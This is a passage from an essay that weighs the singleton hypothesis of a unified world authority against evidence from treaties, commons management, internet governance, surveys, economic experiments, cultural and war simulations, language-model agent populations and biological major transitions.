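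The high seas treaty, which lets its members create nature reserves in waters that no country controls, came into force on 17 January 2026. If members cannot reach consensus on a reserve, three-quarters of them can approve it by vote. This looks like a small step toward a common authority, although a member that objects on certain grounds can exempt itself, and the United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

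WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, by 124 votes to none with 11 abstentions. They postponed the hardest question, how to share dangerous germs and the vaccines made from them, to an annex due a year later. No country could sign until the WHO's assembly adopted the annex, and the agreement would then need 60 ratifications to take effect. Even after a pandemic that killed millions of people, governments wrote into the agreement that it gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations.

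Engineered diseases are closer to the dangers that concern Bostrom, but the prospects for international agreement on controlling them are no better. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) considers how to make every company that sells made-to-order DNA check what its customers are buying. Existing law might need only a clarification to cover this, but the paper predicts that states would struggle to agree even on that.

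### The fishers of Alanya

States that will not accept a ruler may be able to do without one. Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics and was married to Vincent Ostrom, studied communities that managed shared pastures, forests, canals and fisheries themselves. She wanted to know why they succeeded when their neighbours often ruined similar resources.

The Alanya fishery is among her best-known cases. It had about 100 fishers, most in boats with crews of two or three. In the early 1970s they fought over the best places, sometimes violently, and spent time and fuel racing for them. A local cooperative then experimented for about ten years before settling on rules. The fishers spaced the fishing spots so that a net in one did not block fish from the next. From September to January each boat moved one spot east every day, and after that one spot west. Because the fish migrated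 along the coast, this gave everybody a fair chance at them.

The arrangement needed almost no police. A fisher who had waited weeks for a good spot would be there at dawn to claim it, and the rest would back him up because they wanted their own turns respected. They settled most disputes in the coffee house. They also left a signed copy of the list of spots with the mayor and the local police, and relied on a national law that recognised such local arrangements. No similar system took hold at Bodrum, elsewhere on the Turkish coast, because the small fishers there competed with trawlers and tourist boats whose interests were too different from theirs.

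Ostrom's main cases each involved between 50 and 15,000 people within one country. The number of members need not be an obstacle at the global level, since there are only about 200 states. Their unequal power is a greater problem. Ostrom later listed reasons for caution about global commons, including cultural differences, faster change and the need for every state to consent. She also pointed out that humanity has only one globe to experiment with, so it cannot replace bad rules by copying a neighbor, as a village can.

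### Internet routing and city networks

The internet shows that coordination can reach the whole world if the parties want compatible things. It consists of more than 75,000 separate networks, and no central office decides how data travels between them. Each network announces which addresses it can reach, and the operators of neighbouring networks decide whether to accept the announcement and pass it on. All of them use the same protocol, a shared convention (level 2), because a network that used another would cut itself off.

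Trust makes the system cheap to run but fragile. In 2008 Pakistan's government ordered a block on YouTube, and Pakistan Telecom carried it out by announcing a false route to the site. A larger network passed the announcement on, and YouTube was unreachable in much of the world for about two hours. Engineers fixed the problem by contacting each other. Many networks now check announcements against signed records, though no network is required to.

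A small part of the internet is centralised, because the non-profit organisation ICANN coordinates the master list of domain names. After Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russian domains from the list. ICANN refused, saying its role was to keep the internet working, not to punish anyone. If it had agreed, Russia and others would have had a strong reason to set up a list of their own.

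Cities also cooperate across borders. Scholte (2004), in *Globalization and Governance*, argues that the rules of a global society now come from many sources, including cities, regions, private bodies and states, and that no level has authority over the others. C40, a climate network of nearly 100 large cities founded in 2005, fits his description. Its members share designs for bus lanes or building codes, and they can lose their membership if they do not meet its standards.

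C40 reports that about three-quarters of its cities are cutting emissions per person faster than their countries are. Membership may not be the cause, because ambitious cities are more likely to join, and a city's emissions also fall when its country closes coal plants or its factories move away. The evidence from a related European network is slightly better. Angel Hsu and colleagues reported in 2020 that about 60 per cent of more than 1,000 cities in it were on track to meet their targets. This shows progress beyond pledges, but only a comparison with similar cities outside the network could show how much the network contributed.

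Cities also remain subject to their states. New York began charging drivers to enter the centre of Manhattan in January 2025 under state law and with federal approval, which the federal government tried to withdraw the next month. Scholte is right that states can no longer follow everything that crosses their borders, and he cites the 18.5 million containers that passed through Singapore in 2003. But governments still had final authority over those borders when they chose to use it, and in 2020 they closed them to most travellers within weeks.

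More bodies do not necessarily provide better government either. In a 2007 exchange at Cato Unbound, the political scientist Daniel Drezner suggested that overlapping organisations might compete for members and improve, but that powerful states might also take each question to whichever body suited them. He feared a "tragedy of the institutional commons" on problems such as climate change and pandemics, which a group of like-minded countries cannot solve alone.

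### Does a global elite keep states in step?

In *The World Forager Elite* (2020), Hanson argues that the world can act as one without a treaty because the leading people of different countries now form a single community. They read the same things, meet each other and want each other's respect, so their governments adopt similar policies without being ordered to. Assadi cites the essay when he notes that many practices survive even though they put countries at a disadvantage. His example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which are generally more dangerous.

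If Hanson is right, the world could move toward common policies without a common authority, which would be a weak version of Bostrom's universal moral code. In support of this, lockdowns spread across very different countries within a few weeks in March 2020, and only Iran has a legal market in kidneys from living donors. But countries have differed on nuclear power. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France got about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power and China was building more reactors than any other country. China also kept its strict Covid controls until December 2022, long after most countries had dropped them. Where policies do match, governments may simply have reached similar conclusions from the same evidence, or feared blame for being the exception.

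A statistical model in *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* suggests that states influence each other without giving orders. In the model, American ratification of the UN climate convention in 1992 changes the probability that Russia ratifies it, and even that Brazil joins the landmine treaty. Influence does not always produce agreement, because ratification by one state can also make others less likely to ratify.

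Khanna, in *The Coming Entropy Of Our World Order*, expects connection to disperse power. He notes that globalisation has helped countries such as China and India to assert themselves, and that nearly 20 economies now produce more than a trillion dollars a year. He describes the very rich as belonging to no nation but looking after their own families and businesses. The essay is an opinion piece, and some of its forecasts are bold. Still, the American withdrawals are hard to explain on Hanson's account, since a government that cared greatly about the approval of foreign elites would probably not have left so many of their organisations. Hanson's mechanism seems strongest where governments give up little by agreeing and weakest where agreement would affect their military power.

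### Would people accept a world government?

Scholars have often assumed that the public would reject a world government. Ghassim and Pauli tested this with about 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021 in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (2024). They randomly assigned respondents to groups and asked each group about a different design. One group read only the words "world government". Others read about one that was democratic, one that handled global issues and left everything else to national governments, or one with both features.

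| World government described as | Support, countries weighted equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Handling global issues such as climate, poverty and peace | 66% | 69% |
| Handling global issues such as Covid-19 | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and handling global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic and handling global issues such as Covid-19 | 72% | 74% |

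Respondents were randomly assigned a version to read, so the descriptions themselves must have raised support. The population-weighted figures require more caution because they depend heavily on China and India, which have about two-thirds of the 17 countries' population but only about 2,300 of the respondents. Neither country took part in the round that asked about Covid-19, and the samples came from online panels, which leave out many poor and rural people.

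Support was generally higher in populous countries and lower in rich, free and powerful ones. Support for a democratic world government limited to global issues was 71 per cent in China, 64 in Britain, 56 in Russia and 45 in the United States. No version won a majority among Americans, and 70 per cent of those who answered opposed a world government that was not described further. Almost a third of the American sample skipped the question, so only about 31 per cent of all the Americans asked supported even the most detailed version.

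The questions did not mention what respondents might lose, for example that a world parliament could raise their taxes or overrule their country on a matter of war. But people do not reject every global policy once they know what it would cost. *Public International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (2025) describes surveys in the United States and four western European countries about a climate scheme that would cost those countries money. Six in ten respondents preferred a political programme that included it. The surveys also used a list experiment, in which people say how many policies on a list they support but not which ones. It showed no sign that people had exaggerated their support to look good.

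Even sincere support for a world government may have little effect if people rarely think about the subject, since voters can approve of one in a survey and still choose a national leader for unrelated reasons. The same paper notes that politicians hardly ever propose such policies. Ghassim's companion survey, *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit*, found that most people did not regard the present system of global governance as highly undemocratic, which gives them little reason to demand another.

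Governments would also have to give up the power in question, and under existing rules the strongest can refuse. Amending the UN Charter requires ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five with a veto. In the United States, where support is lowest, ratification would require a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

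## Laboratory experiments and simulations of cooperation between groups

Experimenters can change one rule of a game that students play for money and see whether the players then cooperate, and modellers can do the same with simulated societies. Nobody can rerun the 1946 talks between the superpowers with one clause changed. Experiments and simulations therefore isolate the effect of a single change much better than history does, but the players have far less to lose than states do.

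### Choosing to live under sanctions

In *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, Gürerk (2007) describes an experiment he published the year before with Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach. Eighty-four people played in seven groups of 12 for 30 rounds. In each round, every player joined one of two communities, received 20 units of money and decided how many to put into that community's common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the community's members.

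In a community of ten, a player got back only 0.16 of each unit they contributed, so each could earn the most by contributing nothing. But if all ten contributed their 20 units, each got back 32. Every player then received another 20 units. In one of the communities, members could spend these to punish or reward each other after seeing what the others had contributed. Each unit spent took 3 units from the member punished or gave 1 to the member rewarded.

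| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of players, first round | 37% | 63% |
| Average contribution, first round | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| Average earnings, first round | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Share of players, last round | 93% | 7% |
| Average contribution, last round | 19.4 | 0 |

Sanctions lowered earnings at first, because members spent so much on punishing each other. But the punished players began to contribute, so less punishment was needed. From the fifth round on, high contributors in the sanctioning community earned more than free-riders in the other community, and players moved to where earnings were higher. In about 27 per cent of moves to the sanctioning community, a player who had contributed nothing before the move contributed everything after it. Rewards had no clear effect on contributions.

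The change began with a minority, at least 15 per cent of players by Gürerk's estimate, who contributed a lot and paid to punish those who did not. Most newcomers copied them and punished others as soon as they arrived, although they would have earned more by leaving the punishing to somebody else.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries. The result met all their preset criteria in five of the seven laboratories. In Oxford only 64 per cent of players ended up in the sanctioning community, and in Oxford and Warsaw that community did not earn significantly more in the last round. The finding is therefore fairly solid for Europeans who volunteer for experiments, but the researchers warn against extending it to places with different cultural traditions.

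The sanctioning community had no ruler, although almost everyone ended up under its rules, which may seem to support the singleton hypothesis. Its members punished each other, as farmers who share an irrigation ditch do (level 3), and it grew because people could compare two systems and leave the worse one. The result is evidence that enforcement works and that competition between institutions can help people discover this. It provides little evidence about a central authority, which Lo Iacono and colleagues list among the alternatives that still need testing.

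Other experiments did put somebody in charge. In one that Gürerk describes, team leaders could choose between rewarding and punishing their teammates. Nearly all started with rewards, but most later switched to punishment, and cooperation collapsed in the teams whose leaders kept to rewards. A discussion paper co-written by the economist Ernst Fehr reports that judges almost never punish players for cooperating, whereas cooperators are sometimes punished when all players can punish one another. A central authority may therefore punish more accurately than peers do. But a judge in a laboratory cannot use the position to seize everyone's money, and fear of such abuse is one reason states refuse to accept a ruler.

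The original experiment also leaves out the main temptation to stay outside a treaty. Players in the community without sanctions got nothing from the other community's fund, whereas a country outside a climate treaty still benefits from it. All the players were equally strong, nobody could hide a contribution, and the software collected every penalty. No player ruled the others, but unlike great powers, they were all under an outside authority, the experimenter, much as the fishers of Alanya were under the Turkish state.

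### A danger with a known or unknown threshold

Bostrom expects shared dangers to build support for a common authority. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested whether people facing such a danger could avert it without one. The experiment divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought too few chips, a catastrophe cost every member about €15.

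Students first proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, though neither was binding. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and a computerised spinning wheel chose it after they had bought their chips. In half the groups, the size of the loss was also uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20.

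| What the group knew | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average number of chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold and the loss | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| The threshold only | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| The loss only | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 80 |

The incentives explain most of this difference. Suppose the other nine members have each bought 15 chips, making 135. If the threshold is 150, the tenth member can prevent a loss of €15 by buying 15 chips for €6. If the threshold is uncertain, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so every member would gain if they all kept buying. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore creates a collective action problem that is absent when the threshold is known.

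Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when the threshold is known, "nature herself enforces an agreement". No member needs to punish a cheat, because cheating brings on the catastrophe. Of the students who knew the threshold, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, while 82 per cent of those who knew only the loss bought fewer. Even when the threshold was known, one reckless member could make a group fail, and a single broken pledge caused each of the two failures in the first row.

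Better science could help by narrowing the uncertainty about the threshold. With the payoffs above, an expensive chip near the threshold pays for itself only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. At 16, the expected return is €15/16 plus €0.05, just under the chip's €1 cost. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the general prediction of such a dividing line and found that behaviour changes sharply around it.

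Independent powers should thus cooperate most easily when they can all see where disaster begins and can avoid it without giving up much. Bostrom's urn is a much harder case because nobody knows in advance which invention will be fatal. The experiment suggests that independent powers would do too little about such a danger, which strengthens the argument that the world might need an authority. But the students had no way to create one, so we cannot tell whether failure would have led them to accept one.

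The ten students were also risking money the experimenters had just given them, in a game that counted only once. Governments bargain for decades and can respond to what others did last year, which may help them. But they differ enormously in wealth and in how much they would suffer, while the students all faced the same loss.

### Does contact make cultures alike?

Bostrom also imagines a singleton that forms because everyone comes to share the same values. Some early models of social influence imply that contact is enough to bring this about. Flache and Macy (2011) explain in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity* that people in these models keep moving toward the average opinion of those who influence them, so consensus is inevitable unless some group is completely cut off.

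The political scientist Robert Axelrod built a model to explain why differences persist anyway. It places one person on each square of a grid and describes each person's culture as a list of features, such as language, religion and dress. Each feature can take one of several traits, represented here by numbers. The model repeats two steps:

1. Choose a person and one of their neighbours at random. The chance that they interact equals the share of features on which they have the same trait.
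2. If they interact, the person copies one trait from the neighbour on a feature where they differ.

Suppose Ann's culture is 3-7-1-4-9 and her neighbour Bob's is 3-2-1-8-5. They match on the first and third of five features, so they have a 40 per cent chance of interacting. If they do, Ann might copy Bob's second trait and become 3-2-1-4-9. They now match on three features, so their chance of interacting next time is 60 per cent. Each exchange makes another more likely, and if nobody else influences them, Ann and Bob end up with the same culture.

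Carla lives on Bob's other side, and her culture is 6-0-4-7-2. She shares no trait with Bob or Ann, so the chance that she and Bob interact is zero, although they are neighbours. If Carla's other neighbours become like her while Ann's and Bob's become like them, the border between the two groups may never disappear. According to *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture*, the process always stops eventually, with every pair of neighbours either identical or completely different.

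The number of cultures that survive depends on how different people are at the start. In Axelrod's 1997 simulations of 100 people with five features each, one culture survived on average when each feature had five possible traits, but 20 survived when each had 15. Two random people have a 67 per cent chance of matching on at least one feature with five possible traits, and a 29 per cent chance with 15. Axelrod also found that fewer cultures survive if people can interact over longer distances, so a better-connected world is more uniform in his model, though local contact can leave lasting differences.

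Small random changes can remove those differences too. Suppose Carla changes her first trait from 6 to 3. She now matches Bob on one feature, so they have a 20 per cent chance of interacting, and the border may dissolve. Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues (2003), in *Global culture*, found that when such changes are rare, they keep breaking down borders until only one culture is left. When changes come faster than people can copy each other, diversity returns. A large population takes longer to settle than a small one, so a rate of change that unites the small one can keep the large one diverse. *Binary and Multivariate Stochastic Models of Consensus Formation* describes this diversity as constantly shifting, unlike the fixed cultural regions in the original model.

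Flache and Macy then reversed the result again by letting several neighbours influence a person at once, so that the person adopts the trait most common among them. If Carla switches to 3 while the neighbours who influence her all have 6, they will probably bring her back to 6 before Bob's group can affect her. Borders now survive random changes and even some mistakes about who is similar to whom. Flache and Macy conclude that global diversity may depend on groups' ability to discourage innovation among their own members.

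These models show that contact does not automatically produce a common culture. They cannot predict whether the real world will get one, because plausible changes to the rules of influence produce opposite results. The assumption that complete strangers never influence each other is also too strong, since people who share neither language nor religion still trade and copy each other's weapons and medicines. Even a single world culture would only be a shared convention (level 2) unless it included common goals.

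### Connection and invention

Wider contact has a drawback if it leads everyone to work on the same idea. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd tested this in 2016 with groups of six people who tried to discover chemical compounds in a virtual task. According to *Collective minds*, all six worked together throughout in some groups, while in others they worked in three pairs and exchanged members twice. The partly connected groups reached more advanced levels of the task.

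People tend to copy whoever is doing best, so in a fully connected group everyone soon follows the same line of research and nobody develops alternatives that might later have been useful. Separate pairs can explore different lines and combine them when they meet. *Greater than the sum of its parts* reports that groups that first gathered knowledge separately made successful combinations that fully connected groups did not.

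Complete separation would not work well either. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* cites modelling in which an intermediate level of connection is best, because groups with too few links never combine their discoveries. In simulations that *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes, large, fully connected populations are less likely to lose a useful skill, but they also become more alike. In a simulation in *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, once people have about five connections each on average, they suddenly become much better at a few skills but maintain fewer skills overall. *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* says it is still unclear how the pattern of connections affects the speed of progress.

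Separate states that trade and exchange students resemble Derex and Boyd's partly connected groups more than a single worldwide research programme does. But a world state could fund rival laboratories and keep them apart, and independent states could all copy the same leader, so the number of authorities does not determine how connected researchers are. Even if a singleton did invent less, it would have no rival to overtake it. The experiment therefore gives people a reason to value a divided world, but only weak grounds for predicting that the world will stay divided. It also tested groups of six people on a puzzle with a known answer, and the result may not apply to a civilisation that does not know what there is to discover.

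### Simulated wars and the historical map

Conquest can unite people who share no values. Axelrod's 1997 book *The Complexity of Cooperation* describes a simulation of ten actors arranged in a ring. When one actor demands 250 units of wealth from a neighbour, the neighbour must pay or fight. In a fight between two actors, each loses an amount equal to a quarter of the other's wealth. Actors become more committed to each other when one pays the other or they fight on the same side, and less committed when they fight on opposite sides.

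In the simulated world, clusters formed in which the strong protected the weak, collected tribute from them and joined them against outsiders. Nobody in a cluster rebelled against its strongest member, so the clusters behaved much like new states. But they did not settle into a stable order, even in runs of 10,000 simulated years. Weak allies drew strong actors into ruinous wars, and in one run, fighting around year 900 destroyed more than three-quarters of the world's wealth.

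But when every actor could reach every other, as naval powers can, a single powerful actor tended to dominate. This is some of the clearest support in any simulation for the idea that a more connected world comes under one power, but it depends on the rules of combat. The model included no weapon with which a weak state could destroy a strong one, and actors could not join forces against another simply because it was becoming too powerful. *The Complexity of Cooperation* presents the model as a source of ideas to test, not as a forecast.

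Peter Turchin and colleagues compared a simulation with history in *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013). They divided Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 kilometres wide and ran the model from 1500 BC to AD 1500. Each farming square began as an independent community. Communities could acquire customs and institutions that helped large groups hold together, such as shared religions or systems of officials. These were burdensome, so a community was more likely to lose one than gain one. States with more of these customs and institutions won more wars and broke up less often, and winners sometimes imposed their culture on the losers.

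In the model, military technology based on horses, such as chariots and cavalry, spread outward from the steppe and made war more intense, while mountains protected defenders. The model explained 65 per cent of the variation in where and when large states had existed, but only 16 per cent when the spread of military technology was left out. This supports Carneiro's emphasis on war over Wright's emphasis on gains from cooperation, and is consistent with the evidence that steppe nomads helped to unite China.

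The model's good fit to the map does not prove that its mechanism is right, because the steppe was also a trade route and horses could have helped rulers govern large areas as well as conquer them. The model also came after the history it reproduces, as did the later simulation of China and Europe. It stops in 1500, before modern firearms, railways and nuclear weapons changed what a conqueror could expect to gain.

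If the mechanism is right, it counts against a lasting world state. Costly institutions survive in the model because states without them lose wars. A state that had conquered everyone would have no rivals left to fight, so under the model's rules it should gradually lose the institutions that held it together. Real rulers could try to maintain them deliberately, but the model leaves out this kind of planning.

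### Populations of language models

Artificial agents let experimenters study larger groups for longer. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), by Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli, describes experiments with populations of 24 to 200 agents run by large language models, AI systems that read and write text. The experimenters repeatedly paired agents at random, and both agents in a pair chose a name from the same list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters and was not told that it belonged to a larger population.

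The whole population still settled on one name without a leader. Some names won more often than others even when individual agents showed no preference between them, so a population's bias can come from interaction alone. A minority that always used another name could overturn an established choice if it was large enough, and the size needed varied with the model.

This is strong evidence that a population can create a shared convention (level 2) from pairwise contact. But, as with the rule of the road, an agent gains nothing by breaking the convention.

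Games with a temptation to cheat produce less agreement. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) let agents give resources to others, who received twice what the donor gave up. The most successful half of each generation survived, and new agents could learn from the survivors' strategies. Over ten generations, agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous, while those running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did not.

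David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave language models a version of the choice Gürerk's players had between a community with sanctions and one without. Some models reached and sustained high cooperation, while in others cooperation declined or fluctuated. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, had particular trouble cooperating, although some simpler models did well. More intelligent agents are therefore not necessarily better at governing themselves. Developers have since replaced all these models, and the newer ones may behave differently.

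Points in a prompt are also a poor substitute for survival or wealth, and an agent cannot reject the score the experimenter's program gives it. The populations may be unusually easy to unite, because many consist of copies of a single model. Two copies are likely to find the same name obvious or the same division fair. States have no such common origin. They also choose their own leaders, keep secrets and can withdraw.

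## How separate organisms became one in biology

The roughly 30 trillion cells of a human body are close genetic copies of each other because they all descend from one fertilised egg. They nearly always work together, although their distant ancestors were single-celled organisms that lived and reproduced alone. Separate organisms have merged in this way many times in the history of life. A believer in the singleton hypothesis can treat these mergers as a precedent for states, provided that states meet the conditions that made the mergers possible.

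### The major transitions

In *The major evolutionary transitions*, Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995) suggested that complex organisms arose through a short series of changes in the way living things store and pass on information. In several of these changes, units that had reproduced alone came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole.

| Before | After | How the parts reproduce now |
|---|---|---|
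| Separate self-copying molecules | Chromosomes | The cell copies all its genes together |
| Two kinds of simple cell | The complex cells of animals, plants and fungi | Mitochondria, which release energy from food, multiply only inside the cell |
| Single complex cells | Animals and plants with many cells | In most animals, only egg and sperm cells leave descendants |
| Solitary insects | Colonies of ants, honeybees and termites | Workers mostly raise the queen's young |

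Their list also included changes of other kinds, such as the origin of sex, and it ended with human societies and language.

Biologists call a merger of relatives fraternal and a merger of unlike partners egalitarian, following David Queller. Bodies and insect colonies are fraternal. Queller (2000) argues in *Relatedness and the fraternal major transitions* that close kinship allowed some cells in a body and some insects in a colony to give up reproducing. An egalitarian merger produced mitochondria, whose ancestor was a bacterium that came to live inside another single-celled organism, probably more than 1.5 billion years ago.

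In an egalitarian merger, both partners must keep reproducing because neither can produce the other. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, gives the example of lichens, where a fungal cell can never give rise to an algal cell. He says kinship is the main control on conflict in fraternal mergers, while egalitarian ones depend on a fair division of reproduction.

States are more like the unlike partners in an egalitarian merger than the relatives in a fraternal one. If Peru gave up its independence to help Norway, Peru's laws and language would not live on in Norway. Fraternal mergers also seem easier. Multicellular organisms have evolved at least 25 times, according to Clarke (2014) in *Origins of evolutionary transitions*, whereas all known complex cells descend from a single egalitarian merger. But egalitarian mergers are not always so rare, since many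 insects have bacteria living permanently inside their cells.

### What it takes to become one individual

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) sets two conditions for calling a group a new individual. Its members can reproduce only as part of the group, and they have so little conflict that the group acts as if it had a single purpose. Groups usually reach this point in two steps. The members first form a cooperative group, and then they divide up the work, coordinate by signals and come to depend on one another.

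Division of labour is useful when specialists do a task better than generalists. In groups of some cyanobacteria, for example, certain cells photosynthesise and others turn nitrogen into ammonia. A cell can't easily do both at once because photosynthesis produces oxygen, which destroys the enzyme that processes nitrogen. Specialists can eventually come to depend on each other. In the higher termites, queens can no longer feed their young and workers can no longer reproduce.

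It is harder to explain why a worker would give up having young in the first place. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in the 1960s that natural selection favours such a sacrifice when rB > C. C is the number of offspring the helper loses, B is the number its relative gains, and r is their relatedness, roughly the share of genes they share through recent descent. Suppose an animal can give up one offspring so that its sibling has three more. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so rB is 1.5, more than the one offspring lost, and selection favours helping. Half-siblings have a relatedness of 1/4, so rB is 0.75 and selection does not favour it.

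West and colleagues use a version of the rule for helpers that can either raise their mother's young or have their own. This version weights each young animal by its relatedness to the helper. In the example below, a helper can raise 1.5 of its mother's young in the time it would take to raise one of its own.

| The mother's young are the helper's | Value of raising 1.5 of them | Value of one offspring of its own | What selection favours |
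|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 1 | Helping |
| Full siblings | 1.5 × 1/2 = 0.75 | 0.5 | Helping |
| Half-siblings | 1.5 × 1/4 = 0.375 | 0.5 | Breeding |

In every row, the group produces more young if the helper helps. With clones and full siblings, what is best for the group is always best for the helper too. With half-siblings, helping benefits the helper only if it yields more than two young for each one the helper gives up. If it yields between one and two, helping is better for the group but worse for the helper.

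A bigger gain from cooperation can therefore lead half-siblings to help, but it does not give them the same interests. West and colleagues conclude that such gains cannot by themselves make up for low relatedness in a major transition. This weakens Wright's argument that gains from cooperation will lead humanity toward global governance. In biology, such gains have produced many cooperative groups that never became individuals.

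The evidence on how groups form supports the calculation. Organisms that must have many cells have evolved only where the daughter cells stayed together after dividing, which makes the whole group a clone. Slime moulds instead live as single cells until food runs out, and then thousands gather into a stalk topped with spores. The cells in the stalk die, and some strains contribute fewer than their share of these cells. No slime mould has become permanently multicellular. Similarly, insect colonies with permanent workers began only in species whose females mated with one male for life or reproduced without sex.

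### Policing between partners

Punishment can also reduce conflict. A honeybee queen mates with many males, so most of her workers are half-sisters. A worker is more closely related to the queen's sons (1/4) than to a half-sister's sons (1/8). So workers destroy each other's eggs, efficiently enough that few try to lay.

States can't rely on kinship to limit conflict, so they are left with policing. But West and colleagues think policing played a limited part in most fraternal transitions, with bees, ants and wasps as the main exception. Theory suggests that the benefit of extra policing often levels off before conflict disappears, so evolution tends to leave some conflict in place.

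Some partners of different species have kept to partial solutions. Peas, beans and other legumes house bacteria that supply them with nitrogen, and they give more resources to the bacteria that supply more. Both sides can still live and reproduce alone, and bacteria that cheat have not died out. This arrangement is close to an enforced agreement between independent powers (level 3), and it has lasted for tens of millions of years without turning the plant and its bacteria into one organism.

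Organisms merge more readily when each can prosper only if the other does. For example, a bacterium that passes only from a mother insect to her young can multiply only if its host does. Nuclear weapons may have partly tied the great powers' fates together in this way, but short of all-out war, one power can still gain while another declines.

### Conflict inside a body

Even a body is not perfectly united. A cell that divides without restraint can start a cancer, and cancer causes about one in six human deaths. The cancer's cells usually die with the body rather than passing to the next generation, because each new body grows from a single cell. A few cancers outlive the body they began in, including one that has passed from dog to dog for thousands of years.

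Some genes spread at the expense of the rest of the body. A male house mouse with one copy of a gene cluster called the t haplotype may pass it to 90 per cent of his young instead of half, because the cluster disables sperm that lack it. If females pass it to half of their young, the average is 70 per cent. If the cluster did no harm, it would become 1.4 times as common in each generation while rare, and almost 30 times as common after ten. But males with two copies are sterile or die before birth, which limits its spread.

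Mitochondria and the cell nucleus can also conflict, even after more than a billion years together. Plants usually inherit mitochondria through the seed parent, not through pollen. A mitochondrial gene that stops a plant from making pollen therefore does not reduce its own inheritance, and it reaches more offspring if the plant makes more seeds instead. Such genes have spread in many species, and nuclear genes that restore pollen have spread in response.

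Bodies act as one for most purposes despite these conflicts, so rival factions would not necessarily break up a singleton. But each generation of bodies starts afresh from a single cell. A permanent world authority would not, unless it was an AI system that could be reset to a sound earlier copy.

### The Argentine ant

The Argentine ant shows how far cooperation can spread without including everyone. In most ant species, workers attack ants from other nests. Argentine ants accept any ant whose skin carries the right mixture of chemicals, and in the regions they have invaded, that mixture can be the same over huge distances. Tatiana Giraud and colleagues reported in 2002 that one supercolony stretched about 6,000 kilometres along the coasts of southern Europe, from Italy to the Atlantic shore of Spain. Ants from opposite ends do not fight when researchers put them together.

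A second supercolony lives in Catalonia, and worker ants from the two fight to the death where they meet. California has several more, and Melissa Thomas and colleagues estimated in 2006 that millions of workers died within six months along borders near San Diego. No queen commands a supercolony, so no central authority can make peace or surrender on its behalf.

The ants behave much like followers of Bostrom's spreading moral code, except that their rule of favouring their own side spread across half a continent and then met a neighbour with a different version. Codes that favour their own followers can thus divide a world into hostile blocs as well as unite it. People, unlike the ants, can change sides when they see that the other group is winning.

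A supercolony may not last either. Ants in the same nest are often almost unrelated, because each nest has many queens and the ants mix freely. Natural selection does little to keep workers helpful when most of the young they raise are not close relatives. Szathmáry lists supercolonies as only a limited transition, meaning one that has not led to a vast range of new species.

### Are humans becoming parts of a larger organism?

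People already depend on their societies almost as completely as an ant depends on its colony. In *Human societal development*, Carmel (2023) examined the last 12,000 years for three signs of a transition from separate organisms to a single one: the size of the largest political unit, specialisation, and how hard it is for members to live apart from their society. He found that the largest unit had grown from hundreds of people to more than a billion, and that living apart had been nearly impossible since the city-states of Mesopotamia.

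These signs are much weaker evidence about conflict, where human groups differ most from bodies. West and colleagues judge that humans meet neither of their conditions. Most cells in an animal's body leave no descendants after the animal dies, but almost everyone in a human society can have children, and a government does not pass on the genes of soldiers who die for the country.

Szathmáry thinks human groups are too short-lived for a transition in the purely biological sense, but he keeps human society on his list of major transitions because language lets unrelated people negotiate a division of labour and lets groups inherit customs. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025) accepts that human culture may have gone through major transitions but denies that they created new individuals. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025)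 also notes the criticism that human societies are not a case of free-living beings merging into a higher-level one.

In *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, Waring and Wood argue that humans are undergoing a transition in which culture is taking over from genes. People now owe their survival more to hospitals, schools and public health than to their own inherited abilities. According to Nautilus, they suggest that societies could become "superorganisms" that adapt through cultural change, and propose ways to measure how fast this is happening. Even if they are right, their theory gives no particular reason to expect only one superorganism, since societies adapt in this way partly because some do better than others.

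Whether people are merging into states is also a different question from whether states are merging into a single world society. People canneasily live outside every society, but the societies of the Americas and Eurasia lived without each other before 1492.

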